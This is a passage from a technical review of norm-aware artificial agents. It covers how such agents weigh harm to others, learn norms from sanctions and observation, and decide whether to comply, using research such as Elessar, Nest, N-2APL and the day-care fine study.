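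*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. A person is harmed only if they end up below that level, which helps to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. The paper concedes that reasonable people can disagree about the appropriate default. Richens and colleagues object that the definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is impractical for actions that vary continuously, such as choosing a drug dose.

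### Weighing the values of everyone affected

Complying with a norm sometimes involves a trade-off between people. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) consider a phone app that decides who may see its user's location. The user, Frank, has promised to keep his mother Grace informed of where he is. He is in Times Square with his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to reveal Harold's location publicly. Frank enjoys posting, while Harold cares mostly about privacy.

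For each person and each value v, such as privacy or pleasure, the agent scores how well every option serves that value. The score f reflects compliance with norms and any sanctions as well. The agent then calculates the loss compared with the best option for that value:

loss = w_v · (f_best − f) / (f_best − f_worst)

The weight w_v says how much the value matters to that person, and the loss is 0 if every option scores the same. S is the sum of all the losses, and R is the largest of them. The agent chooses the option with the lowest Q:

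Q = k · (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min) + (1 − k) · (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

| Share the location with | S | R | Q when k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the smallest total loss, but most of that loss falls on Harold. The agent therefore tells only Grace, which keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's prohibition. This choice depends on k, because the Q values of the two options are 1 − k and k/3. With k above 0.75, the agent would violate the prohibition.

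Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students about privacy and used the answers to simulate 580 app users in eight kinds of place. The table gives results for a population with mixed attitudes. Higher values are better throughout.

| How the agent decides | Average experience | Worst experience in an interaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follows its own user | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
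| Shares as little as possible | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Follows the majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar mainly helped the people with the worst outcomes. In a population that cared little about privacy, following the majority gave a slightly better average (1.387 against 1.383), but Elessar still had the better worst case. In the simulation, the agents already knew the preferences used to evaluate them, so the results don't show how well they would do if they had to guess what Harold wants.

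Later work applies this concern to the learning of norms. Self-interested agents may settle on norms that exploit some of them. To address this, *Ethical Decision Making in Multi Agent Systems* describes RAWL·E, a method based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. A single ethical principle can have unintuitive results, so Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) combine several in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, though the principles may conflict.

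### One norm, different consequences

The same norm can also affect people differently. In the doctoral thesis *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* (Umeå University), Kammler (2025) gives the example of a limit on the number of guests in a restaurant. The owner may lose income, a guest may miss an evening with friends, and somebody who never eats out loses nothing.

Kammler represents these differences as perspectives. A perspective consists of a person's needs, the actions available to them, what places and objects mean to them socially, and the order in which they rank their values. Each need works like a water tank with a level between 0 and 1, which falls at every time step. When the level drops below a threshold, the need becomes urgent:

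urgency = threshold − level, or 0 if the level is at or above the threshold

Suppose two guests each have a threshold of 0.6 for company, but one's current level is 0.3 and the other's is 0.7. The first has an urgency of 0.3 and the second has none, so turning both away matters more to the first. In the architecture, agents can obey the limit, obey it while working around it, or violate it. If they expect obeying and violating to satisfy their needs equally well, they obey.

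Each of Kammler's agents works out how the norm affects itself. To predict the effects on others, an owner agent would also need estimates of its guests' needs. It might then find that admitting ten people over the limit helps those ten and the owner, but endangers everyone else in the room if the limit exists to slow an infection. A single figure for "harm to others" would hide this difference, so the agent should record the effect on each party separately and add the effects up only when it decides.

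### Comparing losses

Adding up different agents' gains and losses requires a common scale. If the neighbour's loss were recorded as 60 instead of 30, the driver would comply at any weight above 0.25, even though the actual harm to the neighbour was the same. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A designer can adjust the caring coefficients to correct for different scales, but it is hard to know what the coefficients should be.

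Elessar avoids the problem by dividing each loss by the difference between the best and worst options. This makes the unit irrelevant, but it also discards the size of the difference. If the options barely differed in their effect on Harold's privacy, the worst would still count as a loss of 4. R also measures loss on one value at a time, so it can fail to reflect a person's moderate losses on several values.

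Even with a common scale, the designer has to decide whose loss counts most. In one test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, six agents share a doll, and each prefers to find it close to its own door. An agent that considers the average effect on the others leaves the doll near the majority, and one that considers the worst case leaves it where the longest walk is as short as possible. An agent that avoids making anyone worse off puts the doll back where it was, because moving it would harm agent 6.

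### Small harms that add up

All these calculations consider one agent's choice at a time, which can go wrong when many agents face the same choice. A ticketless ride costs the railway 4 in lost fare, so 10,000 of them cost it 40,000. If agents count the 4 for every ride, their calculations include the full loss. But if a designer tells them to ignore losses below 5, perhaps to save computing time, they leave out the entire 40,000.

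Thresholds are harder to deal with. Suppose a fire engine can get past nine illegally parked cars on a street but not ten, and blocking the street does 360 points of expected harm. Twelve cars are parked there. If any one driver had parked elsewhere, the other eleven cars would still have blocked the street, so each driver's counterfactual harm is 0, even though the twelve drivers together caused all 360 points.

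A driver who doesn't know how many others will park there can calculate his expected harm. His car makes a difference only if exactly nine others are parked, so if the chance of that is 1/12, his expected harm is 360/12 = 30. This works before the street fills up, but a driver who can see eleven parked cars calculates 0 again and parks too.

The designer can instead divide the harm equally among those who caused it. Each of the twelve cars then counts 30 points of harm and complies if the weight it gives to others is above 0.5. Equal shares are a convention and no longer measure what one car changes, but they prevent each driver from using the other eleven's violations as an excuse for its own.

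Another option is to compare whole policies. If the same program runs in all twelve cars, its designer is in effect choosing between twelve illegally parked cars and none. Parking illegally would gain the programs 12 × 15 = 180 points in total and do 360 points of harm.

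## Learning consequences from how others react

A driver who has just moved to a city may not know its fines or what the neighbours mind, but he can still find out what happens to people who block a driveway. If he blocks one himself and gets a fine, he learns exactly what it costs him, but only after paying. If he sees a warden fine someone else, he pays nothing, but he has to work out what the fine was for and whether the warden would treat him the same way. Somebody can also tell him about the fine, which works even if nobody has received one for years, as long as the speaker is honest and well informed.

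The agents in the Parking World learned only from their own fines. Other researchers have built agents that also learn from what they see and hear.

### Emotions as sanctions

Tzeng and colleagues designed Noe, the simulated queue outside a shop, to test whether emotional reactions help a norm become established. It has 400 agents, which lose health at every step and die if they don't get food. The shop serves eight at a time. An agent can wait its turn or push in, which makes others wait longer.

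An emotion in this simulation is a positive or negative number. After acting, an agent gives itself a negative emotion, such as guilt, if it broke the norm. It then reacts to what the others did. An agent gains 1 point for complying and the positive emotion that follows, loses 1 for violating and the negative emotion, and loses 500 for dying. The emotions around an agent also affect its next choice by amplifying the result it expects, so an agent surrounded by angry customers expects a worse outcome from pushing in.

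The table compares Noe with three other societies, averaged over ten runs.

| Society | How often agents follow the norm | Deaths | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | always | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| No sanctions | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Sanctions without emotions | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

The norm took hold after about 100 steps in Noe, compared with 1,500 in the society that used sanctions alone. During that delay, agents that had not yet learned to queue took advantage of those that had, and many of the agents that waited died. The short waiting time in that society is not a success, because over 40% of the customers had died.

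Noe's agents had the same waiting time as agents that always obey, and almost as many deaths. The emotions made them comply, but the results don't show that they could recognise when pushing in was justified. Noe's agents also estimated the outcome of each action, while the agents in the sanctioning society relied on past experience, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the emotions from the effect of estimating outcomes.

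### Warnings and hints

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, developed this work into a framework called Nest. Their example is Becka, who goes to a café with symptoms of COVID-19. Another customer may report her, and she then has to quarantine. Tzeng and colleagues call only this kind of reaction a sanction. The customer may instead tell her that people who go out with symptoms have to quarantine (a "tell"), or just be cold towards her (a "hint"). Becka has to interpret a hint, and may wrongly take someone's coldness as directed at her.

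All the agents use Q-learning. A forced quarantine lowers the agent's reward by 1 when it happens. A tell or a hint works earlier, by adding a shaping reward F to the ordinary reward r:

r′ = r + F

F = γ · κ · Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Φ is the sanction the agent has heard about, and κ is the probability the agent assigns to it, which is 0.5 after a tell and 0.3 after a hint. Suppose Becka is at home, Φ is −1 for visiting the café and 0 for staying in, and γ is 0.9. Going to the café lowers her reward by 0.45 after a tell and 0.27 after a hint, even if nobody has ever sent her into quarantine.

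Taken literally, the formula also gives her 1 point for going home again, so a short visit would bring a net gain. Multiplying both terms by κ would remove this gain. The agents also never learn κ from experience, so they find a neighbour whose last hundred warnings proved wrong as convincing as one who is always right.

Tzeng and colleagues simulated 100 agents that move between their homes, a park, a café and a clinic. Thirty of the agents are infected at the start. A norm forbids agents with visible symptoms from going to public places, but agents sometimes misjudge each other's health, and mistake a healthy agent for a sick one 20% of the time. The four societies with reactions use the same total amount of communication so that the comparison is fair. The results are averages over 20 runs.

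| Society | Reactions | Infected agents at home | Vaccinated | Dead | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | none | 61% | 82% | 41% | 0.19 |
| Penalty | 38% quarantine | 96% | 37% | 20% | 0.26 |
| Tell | 20% quarantine, 18% tells | 95% | 35% | 21% | 0.26 |
| Emote | 20% quarantine, 18% emotions | 95% | 33% | 29% | 0.23 |
| Nest | 20% quarantine, 18% hints | 99% | 94% | 2% | 0.31 |

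Replacing almost half of the quarantines with tells hardly changed the results, so a warning was about as effective as a sanction. Earlier research on people is consistent with this. *Punish and Voice* (2013), from which Nest takes its tells, compared punishment, messages, and both together in a game where players could contribute to a common fund. Tzeng and colleagues report that the combination led to higher and more stable cooperation, both among people and in a simulation.

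The comparison between Emote and Nest is the most useful for someone building a norm-aware agent. Agents in both societies receive emotional reactions, but only Nest's agents treat them as a sign that a sanction may follow. With this addition, deaths fell from 29% to 2%.

The results are weaker evidence that hints work better than tells, because Tzeng and colleagues balanced the number of communications but not their total strength. A hint has an immediate effect with a weight of 0.5, like an emotion in Emote, and also counts as a warning with a weight of 0.3. A tell counts only as a warning, with a weight of 0.5.

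Much of Nest's advantage also seems to come from vaccination, which the norm does not require. Vaccination was common where agents faced no reactions from others, and much rarer in the three societies besides Nest where they did. One possible reason is that the clinic counts as a public place, so an agent that looks ill risks quarantine by going there. If so, agents learned from the sanctions to avoid the clinic, where they could have been vaccinated. This doesn't explain why Nest's agents went anyway. Tzeng and colleagues say only that the agents learned that vaccination maximised their payoff.

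### Predicting what a group will punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky and colleagues let agents discover what their group disapproves of, whereas Nest's designers decided in advance what a hint means. Whenever one agent could punish another, every agent receives a record of what the potential punisher saw (c) and whether it punished (z = 1) or not (z = 0). They compare this to traffic, where each moment when a driver could honk at you but doesn't counts as approval.

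Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, Ψ(c), which estimates how likely the group is to punish what it sees. Training minimises the average of

−z · log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) · log(1 − Ψ(c))

so confident wrong predictions count most heavily. The agent then gets extra reward for punishing another agent when Ψ is at least 0.5, and loses reward for punishing when it is lower. Agents therefore start to punish the same things, and learn from their own punishments what to avoid.

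One test was a game in which sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone benefits if the group agrees on one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries, the other half get twice as much from green, and they would all rather eat than plant. Each agent takes on the colour of the berries it last planted and may turn grey after eating, which lets the others see who is planting. One hit from a punishing beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the agent from the game for another 25 steps.

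Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers settled more firmly on a single colour than groups of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents did. On average, that colour made up more than half the berries. The groups with classifiers also earned more reward, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They didn't punish less often, so the improvement must have come from punishing different behaviour. A second game, in which agents must agree on which kind of pollution to clean up, gave similar results over ten runs.

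Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents that learned only from the sanctions they observed directly. These agents did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with access to every sanction. With fewer examples, they may have learned the norm less accurately.

The classifier predicts a reaction from the punisher's point of view. To use the classifier before breaking a norm, an agent would have to imagine how it would look to others afterwards. For example, a driver would have to picture his car from the neighbour's window.

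### When a pointless rule helps

A sanction can also teach an agent to avoid harm whose cause it can't identify. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which agents eat berries of 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. A berry is worth 4 points, but 100 steps after eating a poisonous one, an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. By then it has usually eaten many others, so it's hard to tell which one was responsible.

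In one version of the game, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one appears to the others in a different colour. Any agent that then hits it with a punishing beam gains 15 points, and the violator loses 35. Once the violator has eaten twelve more berries, the poison has taken away more points than the punishment does, but the punishment can come much sooner. Agents did better with this taboo than without it, and they could learn to avoid the berry without finding out that it was poisonous.

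Another version adds a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same punishment. This rule protects nobody, and the group loses 20 points overall with every successful punishment. Even so, the agents learned to punish violations and avoid taboo berries faster and more reliably, and the group did better in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Agents have to learn to aim the beam and recognise violators, and they lose 20 points if they punish an agent that isn't marked as a violator. The extra taboo gives them more chances to practise the skills they need to enforce the useful one.

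The benefit may depend on the game's setup. The rules determine who has broken a taboo and reward agents for punishing them, so the agents don't have to agree on the norms or find a reason to enforce them. In a later journal article, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster and colleagues again conclude that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general, including norms that affect welfare.

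*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examines whether people who watch others punish certain violations can infer the underlying rules of enforcement and apply those rules to new violations.

### A sanction as information

In all these simulations, sanctions eventually affect behaviour through reward. Leibo and colleagues set out a different account in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* and extended it in 2026. They model a person as something like a language model. He acts by predicting what someone like him would do in a situation like the one he is in, and doesn't need a reward to maximise.

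A sanction is then a piece of information that changes the prediction. Let a be riding without a ticket, b buying one, and c everything the passenger currently has in mind. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a reaction s counts as a sanction of a if

p(a | c) > p(b | c), but p(a | c, s) < p(b | c, s)

The passenger may have received the sanction, watched it, or heard about it. In the paper's example, someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears this, so the remark doesn't punish him, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

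Four of the researchers had also worked on Vinitsky's agent, which the 2026 paper places among the reward-based theories it opposes. One of the paper's objections is that the designer has to choose the rewards, and small changes to them can reverse the result. These choices can be arbitrary. In Noe, the penalty for dying is 500 times the penalty for violating the norm, while in Nest it is only twice the penalty for a quarantine.

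### What an agent learns by watching

We can compare the two views by considering an agent that has only watched others. Ordinary Q-learning updates the value of an action only when the agent takes it, so the agent would learn nothing from seeing others fined a thousand times. This supports Leibo and colleagues' objection that standard reinforcement learning does not easily explain how people learn norms by observation.

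But a reward-maximising agent can also have a model of what would happen to it, and update that model when it sees someone else fined. The table shows what each kind of agent should do under these definitions.

| What the agent has seen | Q-learning alone | Maximises reward with a model | Predicts what is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors fine people like it | no change | complies if the expected fine is high enough | complies more |
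| Inspectors fine people, but can't fine this agent | no change | no change | complies more if it sees itself as in the same role |
| Passengers criticise someone who has already left | no change | complies more only if it expects criticism to cost it something | complies more |
| The fine doubles, with the same number of inspections | no change | complies more if the change makes violating unprofitable | depends on what it has learned about people's response to fines |

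The second case distinguishes the views best. If an agent that nobody can punish still changes its behaviour after watching a sanction, it has learned more from the sanction than what punishment to expect for itself. The last case is less useful because Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour and say their theory can explain this too, so either result could fit the theory.

The simulations don't settle the question. Nest's agents can see how others react to a violator in the same place, but they share a single learned policy, so each agent also learns directly from the others' punishments. Vinitsky's agents learn by observation which behaviour their group punishes, but they still learn from reward whether to comply.

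An agent that predicts what is appropriate may comply with a norm without expecting any consequences. Leibo and colleagues accept that a person may ask what would follow from each option, but they treat this as one of several learned ways of deciding. A designer who wants the agent to know the consequences has to make it work out what would follow from each option and record the answer.

### Learning too little from rare sanctions

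An agent that has never seen anyone fined may conclude that fines don't happen. Suppose a commuter watches 20 people ride without a ticket and none of them gets caught. If the detection probability were 14%, he would still see this about one time in twenty. With a fine of 60, the expected fine per ride could be as high as 8, twice the price of a ticket. He would have to see about 44 such rides without a fine to rule out, with the same confidence, that buying a ticket is cheaper. Ten commuters who share their observations can collect 44 examples much faster than one.

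Correcting for the rarity of sanctions can make an agent overestimate their probability. Vinitsky and colleagues trained their classifier on samples of up to 32 punishments and 1,024 occasions without one, and gave both groups equal weight. The equal weighting keeps the classifier from always predicting no punishment, but its output is no longer the actual probability of a sanction. An output of 0.8 means that what the agent sees is four times as likely on occasions with a punishment as on those without. If agents punish on 3% of all occasions, the actual probability is about 11%. An agent that multiplied the fine by 0.8 would overestimate the expected cost about sevenfold.

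Sanctions can also become rare because they worked. When agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no new examples of it being punished and may stop classifying it as forbidden. In the pollution game, agents whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then got worse. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this kind of forgetting, though the classifiers may also have learned from random early behaviour to punish cooperative agents. To solve this, they stopped training the classifier after a fixed time, which also prevents it from learning new norms.

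### Learning from biased or mistaken reactions

Suppose a ticket costs 4 and the fine for riding without one is 60. Inspectors check 10% of young passengers and 2% of older ones, and each group makes up half the passengers. A young agent that learns from sanctions against all passengers estimates its risk of being checked at 6%. This gives an expected fine of 3.60, which is less than the ticket price, so the agent rides without a ticket. Its actual expected fine is 6. To avoid this mistake, the agent should give more weight to sanctions against people whom inspectors would treat the same way.

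A classifier could also learn the wrong rule. If it sees passengers' ages but not their tickets, it may learn that inspectors disapprove of young people. An agent that uses this classifier and is rewarded for punishing in line with the group would then add to the discrimination, and its sanctions would become training data for others. A designer can look for this by comparing how often inspectors sanction people of different ages for the same behaviour. The agent should learn any difference in these rates as a fact about the inspectors, not as part of the norm.

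Some punishments have nothing to do with a norm. In the berry game, agents also use the beam to drive off competitors, and the classifier counts these attacks as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that one of the first patterns the classifier learned may have been that agents hit anyone who might reach a berry before them.

People can also react badly to behaviour just because it is unusual. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, much enforcement is probably very simple, in that unfamiliar behaviour makes observers feel bad, so they become less friendly. If passengers stare at someone carrying a ladder, an agent may wrongly infer a rule against carrying ladders. It could check whether the stares stop once people get used to the sight.

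### Habits and norms with a point

Even a perfect record of sanctions doesn't show why a norm exists. In Köster and colleagues' game, the taboos on the poisonous and the harmless berry look the same to an agent that hasn't discovered the poison. In some of Vinitsky's runs, groups settled on blue berries, although every agent preferred another colour. An agent that saw others punished for planting red might think red berries were harmful.

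The opposite mistake, treating a useful norm as mere habit, can be more dangerous. Köster and colleagues describe a custom in parts of Latin America of adding ash when cooking maize. People who follow it can usually explain it only as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. An agent that dismissed the custom because it could find no purpose for it would put people at risk.

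An agent that has seen only the sanctions for violating a norm should record the norm's purpose as unknown. It can then look for other evidence of the purpose, such as the health of people who don't follow the norm.

A norm can also persist after it has lost its purpose or its support. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on texts such as children's stories may keep following norms that people have abandoned. Leibo and colleagues think that habits people absorb through repetition change slowly and usually override rules they have only recently heard. If the same is true of an agent, telling it that a norm has changed may not be enough, and it may also need to see people break the old norm without anyone objecting.

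## Deciding whether to comply

An agent that has predicted a fine, a loss of trust and some harm to other people still has to choose whether to comply. Several of the systems described so far first reduce everything to one number. AOPL-P adds up penalty points, ν-BDI calculates a utility, and the Parking World agents compare expected rewards. Winikoff and colleagues' commuter agent instead keeps the properties of each option separate, and its programmer defines which options it prefers. They designed it this way because people don't usually just compare the price of a ticket with the fine. A passenger who pays may also feel like a good citizen and avoid worrying about an embarrassing inspection.

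### From a norm to a choice in four steps

The programmer carries out the first three steps in advance, and the agent carries out the last one while it runs.

The programmer first turns the norm into a goal with three plans. What each plan does depends on whether the norm is an obligation or a prohibition:

| Plan | When the agent may use it | "Must have a ticket" | "Must not make phone calls" |
|---|---|---|---|
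| Violate | the norm applies to it | do nothing | make the call |
| Comply | the norm applies to it | buy a ticket | do nothing |
| Not applicable | the norm doesn't apply to it | do nothing | make the call |

If the norm applies to everybody, the programmer can leave out the last plan. If the norm requires a state that no single action achieves, the plan to comply contains a sub-goal, which needs plans of its own.

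Next, the programmer links this new goal to the agent's goal-plan tree. For an obligation, the link belongs at a point where the agent can do what the norm requires. If the railway sells tickets online, the link can start from the whole train plan, but if it sells them only at the station, the link must come after the commuter arrives there and before he boards. For a prohibition, the programmer replaces every phone call in the tree with a link, because the call is now part of the norm's own plans.

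The third step is to attach valuings, which are properties that count for or against an option, such as "fast" or "costs a fine". The costs below are relative, not amounts of money.

| Option | Speed | Sustainable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, if it is close enough | slow | yes | 0 |
| Book a shared ride | fast | no | 3 |
| Drive, if he has a car | fast | no | 2 |
| Take the train and buy a ticket | medium | yes | 1, for the public good |
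| Take the train without a ticket | medium | yes | 1.5 (expected fine), plus a loss of reputation |

The programmer estimates the expected fine from the size of the fine and the chance of being fined. Winikoff and colleagues don't prescribe how to combine the two, because people tend not to multiply them.

The cost of the ticket and the fine initially belong to the norm's plans, which the agent reaches only after choosing the train. The programmer therefore carries these valuings up the link to the train plan. Otherwise, the agent would choose the train because it seemed free, and only then find that it had to pay or risk a fine.

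When the agent has to choose between plans, it looks for the best of those it can use. A plan p is best if the agent prefers no other available plan p′:

best(p) = there is no p′ such that pref(val(p′), val(p))

val(p) stands for the valuings of p, and pref(x, y) means that the agent prefers x to y. The preferences must not be circular, but they don't have to rank every pair of options. If several plans are best, the platform chooses among them as it normally would.

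The commuter prefers faster options to slower ones. If he values sustainability, he treats a sustainable option as one step faster than it is. Between options of the same speed, he prefers the cheaper one, after multiplying any spending on the public good by a factor a. A factor below 1 means he values such spending.

### What the commuter does

Suppose the commuter values sustainability, has a car and lives too far away to walk. He treats the train and the car as equally fast, so the decision depends on cost.

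If a is 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5. This is less than the expected fine of 1.5 and the 2 he would spend on driving, so he takes the train and buys a ticket. If a is 2, the ticket counts as 2, which is more than the expected fine, so he knowingly risks the fine and takes the train without a ticket.

He stops buying the ticket when a rises above 1.5. An agent that treats the ticket like any other expense has an a of 1, so it still buys the ticket. The fare-dodger in this example counts each unit of public spending as twice as bad as money spent on anything else, which goes further than simply not valuing it.

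In another case, a is 1 and driving costs 0.8, compared with 1 for the ticket and 1.5 for the expected fine. An agent that knows nothing about tickets would take the train, but the norm-aware agent drives. If a were 0.5, the norm-aware agent would stay on the train and pay. The ticket norm can therefore lead an agent that values sustainability to drive, unless the agent also values public spending.

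A commuter who doesn't value sustainability drives at the original cost of 2, because he considers speed first. If he has no car, he books a shared ride for 3. Raising or abolishing the fine would have no effect on him.

The loss of reputation doesn't affect anyone's decision in this example because neither preference includes it, although the programmer records it as a valuing. To make it count, the programmer would have to add a preference, such as avoiding a loss of reputation when two options cost about the same. The railway's lost fare would need both a valuing and a preference to count.

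The method also works when there are several ways to violate a norm. For example, passengers who are entitled to a cheaper ticket must carry a card to prove it. They can break this norm by riding without a ticket or by buying the cheaper ticket and leaving the card at home. Winikoff and colleagues assume that inspectors might be less likely to fine someone for a missing card, so leaving it at home may have a lower expected fine.

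The agent can also reconsider after a plan fails. In one variation, a norm limits working from home to three days a week. The commuter has used up his days and sets off for the office, but the journey fails and he is about to be late for a meeting. Being on time matters more to him than complying, so he works from home and knowingly violates the norm.

### Limits of the method

Winikoff and colleagues implemented the example in Jason, a widely used BDI platform, where each link takes one line of code. But the programmer has to find where the links go by hand. Software could find these places given a description of every action's effects, but Winikoff and colleagues doubt that writing those descriptions would be worth the extra work.

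Without look-ahead, the method also can't directly handle a norm that forbids a state. Winikoff and colleagues suggest rewriting it as a norm about an action, such as replacing "don't be on the train without a ticket" with "don't board without a ticket". This often works, but the two norms are not equivalent, because a passenger whose ticket expires during the journey breaks only the original norm.

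The programmer must know every norm in advance, since a norm that appears later would require the agent to add plans while it runs. Winikoff and colleagues have not yet built a larger system or measured how much the additional reasoning slows an agent down. Their example shows that an agent can make all three kinds of choice, but it does not show how well the method works when dozens of norms affect the same plan.

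### Strict priorities

N-2APL, the programming language for norm-aware agents that Alechina and colleagues introduced in 2012, uses a simpler rule. The programmer ranks the agent's goals and the sanctions it could receive in a single order. Achieving a goal or avoiding a sanction then always takes priority over any number of lower-ranked goals and sanctions.

The agent considers its plans from highest to lowest priority, and a plan to meet an obligation has the same priority as the sanction it avoids. The agent schedules a plan if it can finish on time without making a more important plan late and doesn't violate a prohibition that ranks above the plan's goal. Some plans need the agent's full attention, so it can carry out only one of these at a time. Others can run in parallel, such as eating a sandwich while riding a train.

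The paper's example is a researcher who has agreed to review papers for a conference and then has a family emergency. A late review puts the researcher on a blacklist. Suppose that it is 9:00 and that each task takes three hours:

| Task | Priority | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with the emergency | highest | 12:00 |
| Review paper 2 | middle | 17:00 |
| Review paper 1 | lowest | 15:00 |

The agent schedules the emergency from 9:00 to 12:00 and then paper 2. Paper 1 would meet its deadline only if it came before paper 2, but paper 2 would then finish at 18:00, an hour late. The agent therefore drops paper 1 and accepts the sanction.

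A programmer can use the same mechanism to produce agents with different characters. An agent that ranks every obligation above its own goals is "social" in the paper's terminology, and one that ranks its own goals above every obligation is "selfish". In the worst case, a selfish agent receives every possible sanction.

Alechina and colleagues chose strict priorities partly to save computation. Finding the set of plans with the highest total value would be a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. The problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every large case quickly. With strict priorities, N-2APL's scheduling time grows only with the square of the number of plans.

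This speed means that the agent can miss a better schedule. If three plans have equal priority and the agent has time for either the first alone or the other two together, N-2APL may schedule the first, although the other two would achieve more. The guarantee also requires knowing in advance how long each plan takes and leaving out prohibitions that expire at a certain time.

Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues later connected N-2APL to 2OPL, a language for programming the organisation that issues the norms. The agents and the organisation share a store of facts about the environment and about the norms and sanctions in force.

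### Violations that don't add up

*Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2016) gives another reason to avoid adding up penalties. Suppose the punishment for disclosing a top-secret document is ten times as severe as for disclosing a secret one. An agent that adds up penalties would conclude that disclosing ten secret documents is as bad as disclosing one top-secret document, which may not be what whoever set the punishments meant.

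They therefore rank norms by severity. If one norm ranks above another, violating it once is worse than violating the other any number of times. The ranking can be partial, so the designer does not have to rank every norm against every other.

They built this into a model for a team of agents, each of which sees only part of its surroundings. It extends a type of MDP called a Dec-POMDP and keeps a record of which norms have come into force or expired, so that the team can deal with deadlines. Each state has a severity level k, which depends on the violations in it, and m is the highest level. The cost of being in the state is

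cost = ε^(m − k)

where ε is a very small positive number. With three levels, the costs are ε², ε and 1. However often the agents pay ε, the total stays below 1 if ε is small enough.

The formula gives a state with two minor violations a higher level than a state with only one. Breaking two minor norms at the same moment therefore counts as worse than breaking one of them any number of times, an odd conclusion of the kind the model was meant to let designers avoid.

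Gasparini and colleagues tested the model on agents that guard a restricted area of sea and have to intercept unauthorised boats before a deadline. With two guards and three boats, recording the history of four norms raised the number of states from 781 to 28,360. The agents saved time by concentrating on situations likely to lead to severe violations. In this case, that cut the time needed to calculate a first policy from 1,415 seconds to about 1,040, with no significant loss of quality. The tests compare ways of solving the model, so they don't show that ranking violations leads to better decisions than adding up penalties.

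### When the rules disagree

Suppose an agent has to deliver a report and every available plan may leak documents. The penalty is 10 points for a top-secret leak and 1 point for a secret one. In N-2APL, delivering the report ranks above avoiding a secret leak and below avoiding a top-secret one. For the severity model, assume the leaks happen one at a time.

| Choice | Lowest expected total | N-2APL | Severity levels |
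|---|---|---|---|
| One top-secret leak or eight secret leaks | eight secret | eight secret | eight secret |
| One top-secret leak or twelve secret leaks | one top-secret | twelve secret | twelve secret |
| One secret leak or five secret leaks | one secret | either | one secret |
| A 1% chance of a top-secret leak or one certain secret leak | the 1% chance | depends on how the programmer described the plan | one secret |

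N-2APL compares a plan's goal only with the most serious prohibition the plan violates, so it treats one secret leak the same as five. It also does not represent probabilities. The agent treats a top-secret leak as certain if the programmer lists it among the plan's effects, and ignores it if the programmer leaves it out because it is unlikely.

The severity model does include probabilities, but if it is taken literally, even a tiny chance of a worse violation outweighs any number of certain lesser ones. An agent that ranked injuries above parking violations would park illegally every day to make an injury slightly less likely. A designer can soften this by replacing 1/ε with a large finite number, such as the 100,000 that Gasparini and colleagues use when they report the size of their results. The agent would then accept a risk of less than 1 in 100,000 of the worse violation to avoid a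 certain violation one level down. The vacuum-cleaning robot described earlier makes the same kind of compromise by giving injuries a weight of 40,000.

Adding up expected costs suits violations that someone can compensate for, such as unpaid fares. A strict order of priority is better where the designer would accept no trade-off, as with top-secret documents. The preferences that Winikoff and colleagues describe can express either rule, so a programmer can add up unpaid fares and still refuse to trade them against injuries.

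### When a fine becomes a price

All these rules can produce an agent that responds only to sanctions and treats a fine like a fee. People sometimes reason this way too, and a fine may even encourage them to.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents had to collect their children by 16:00. If parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child, but the contract didn't mention any consequence for the parents. After four weeks of observation, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, which the centre added to their monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. The researchers removed the fine at the start of week 17 and continued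 counting late parents for four more weeks.

Averaging their figures for the individual centres gives the following number of late arrivals per centre each week:

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, the first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, the whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
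| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

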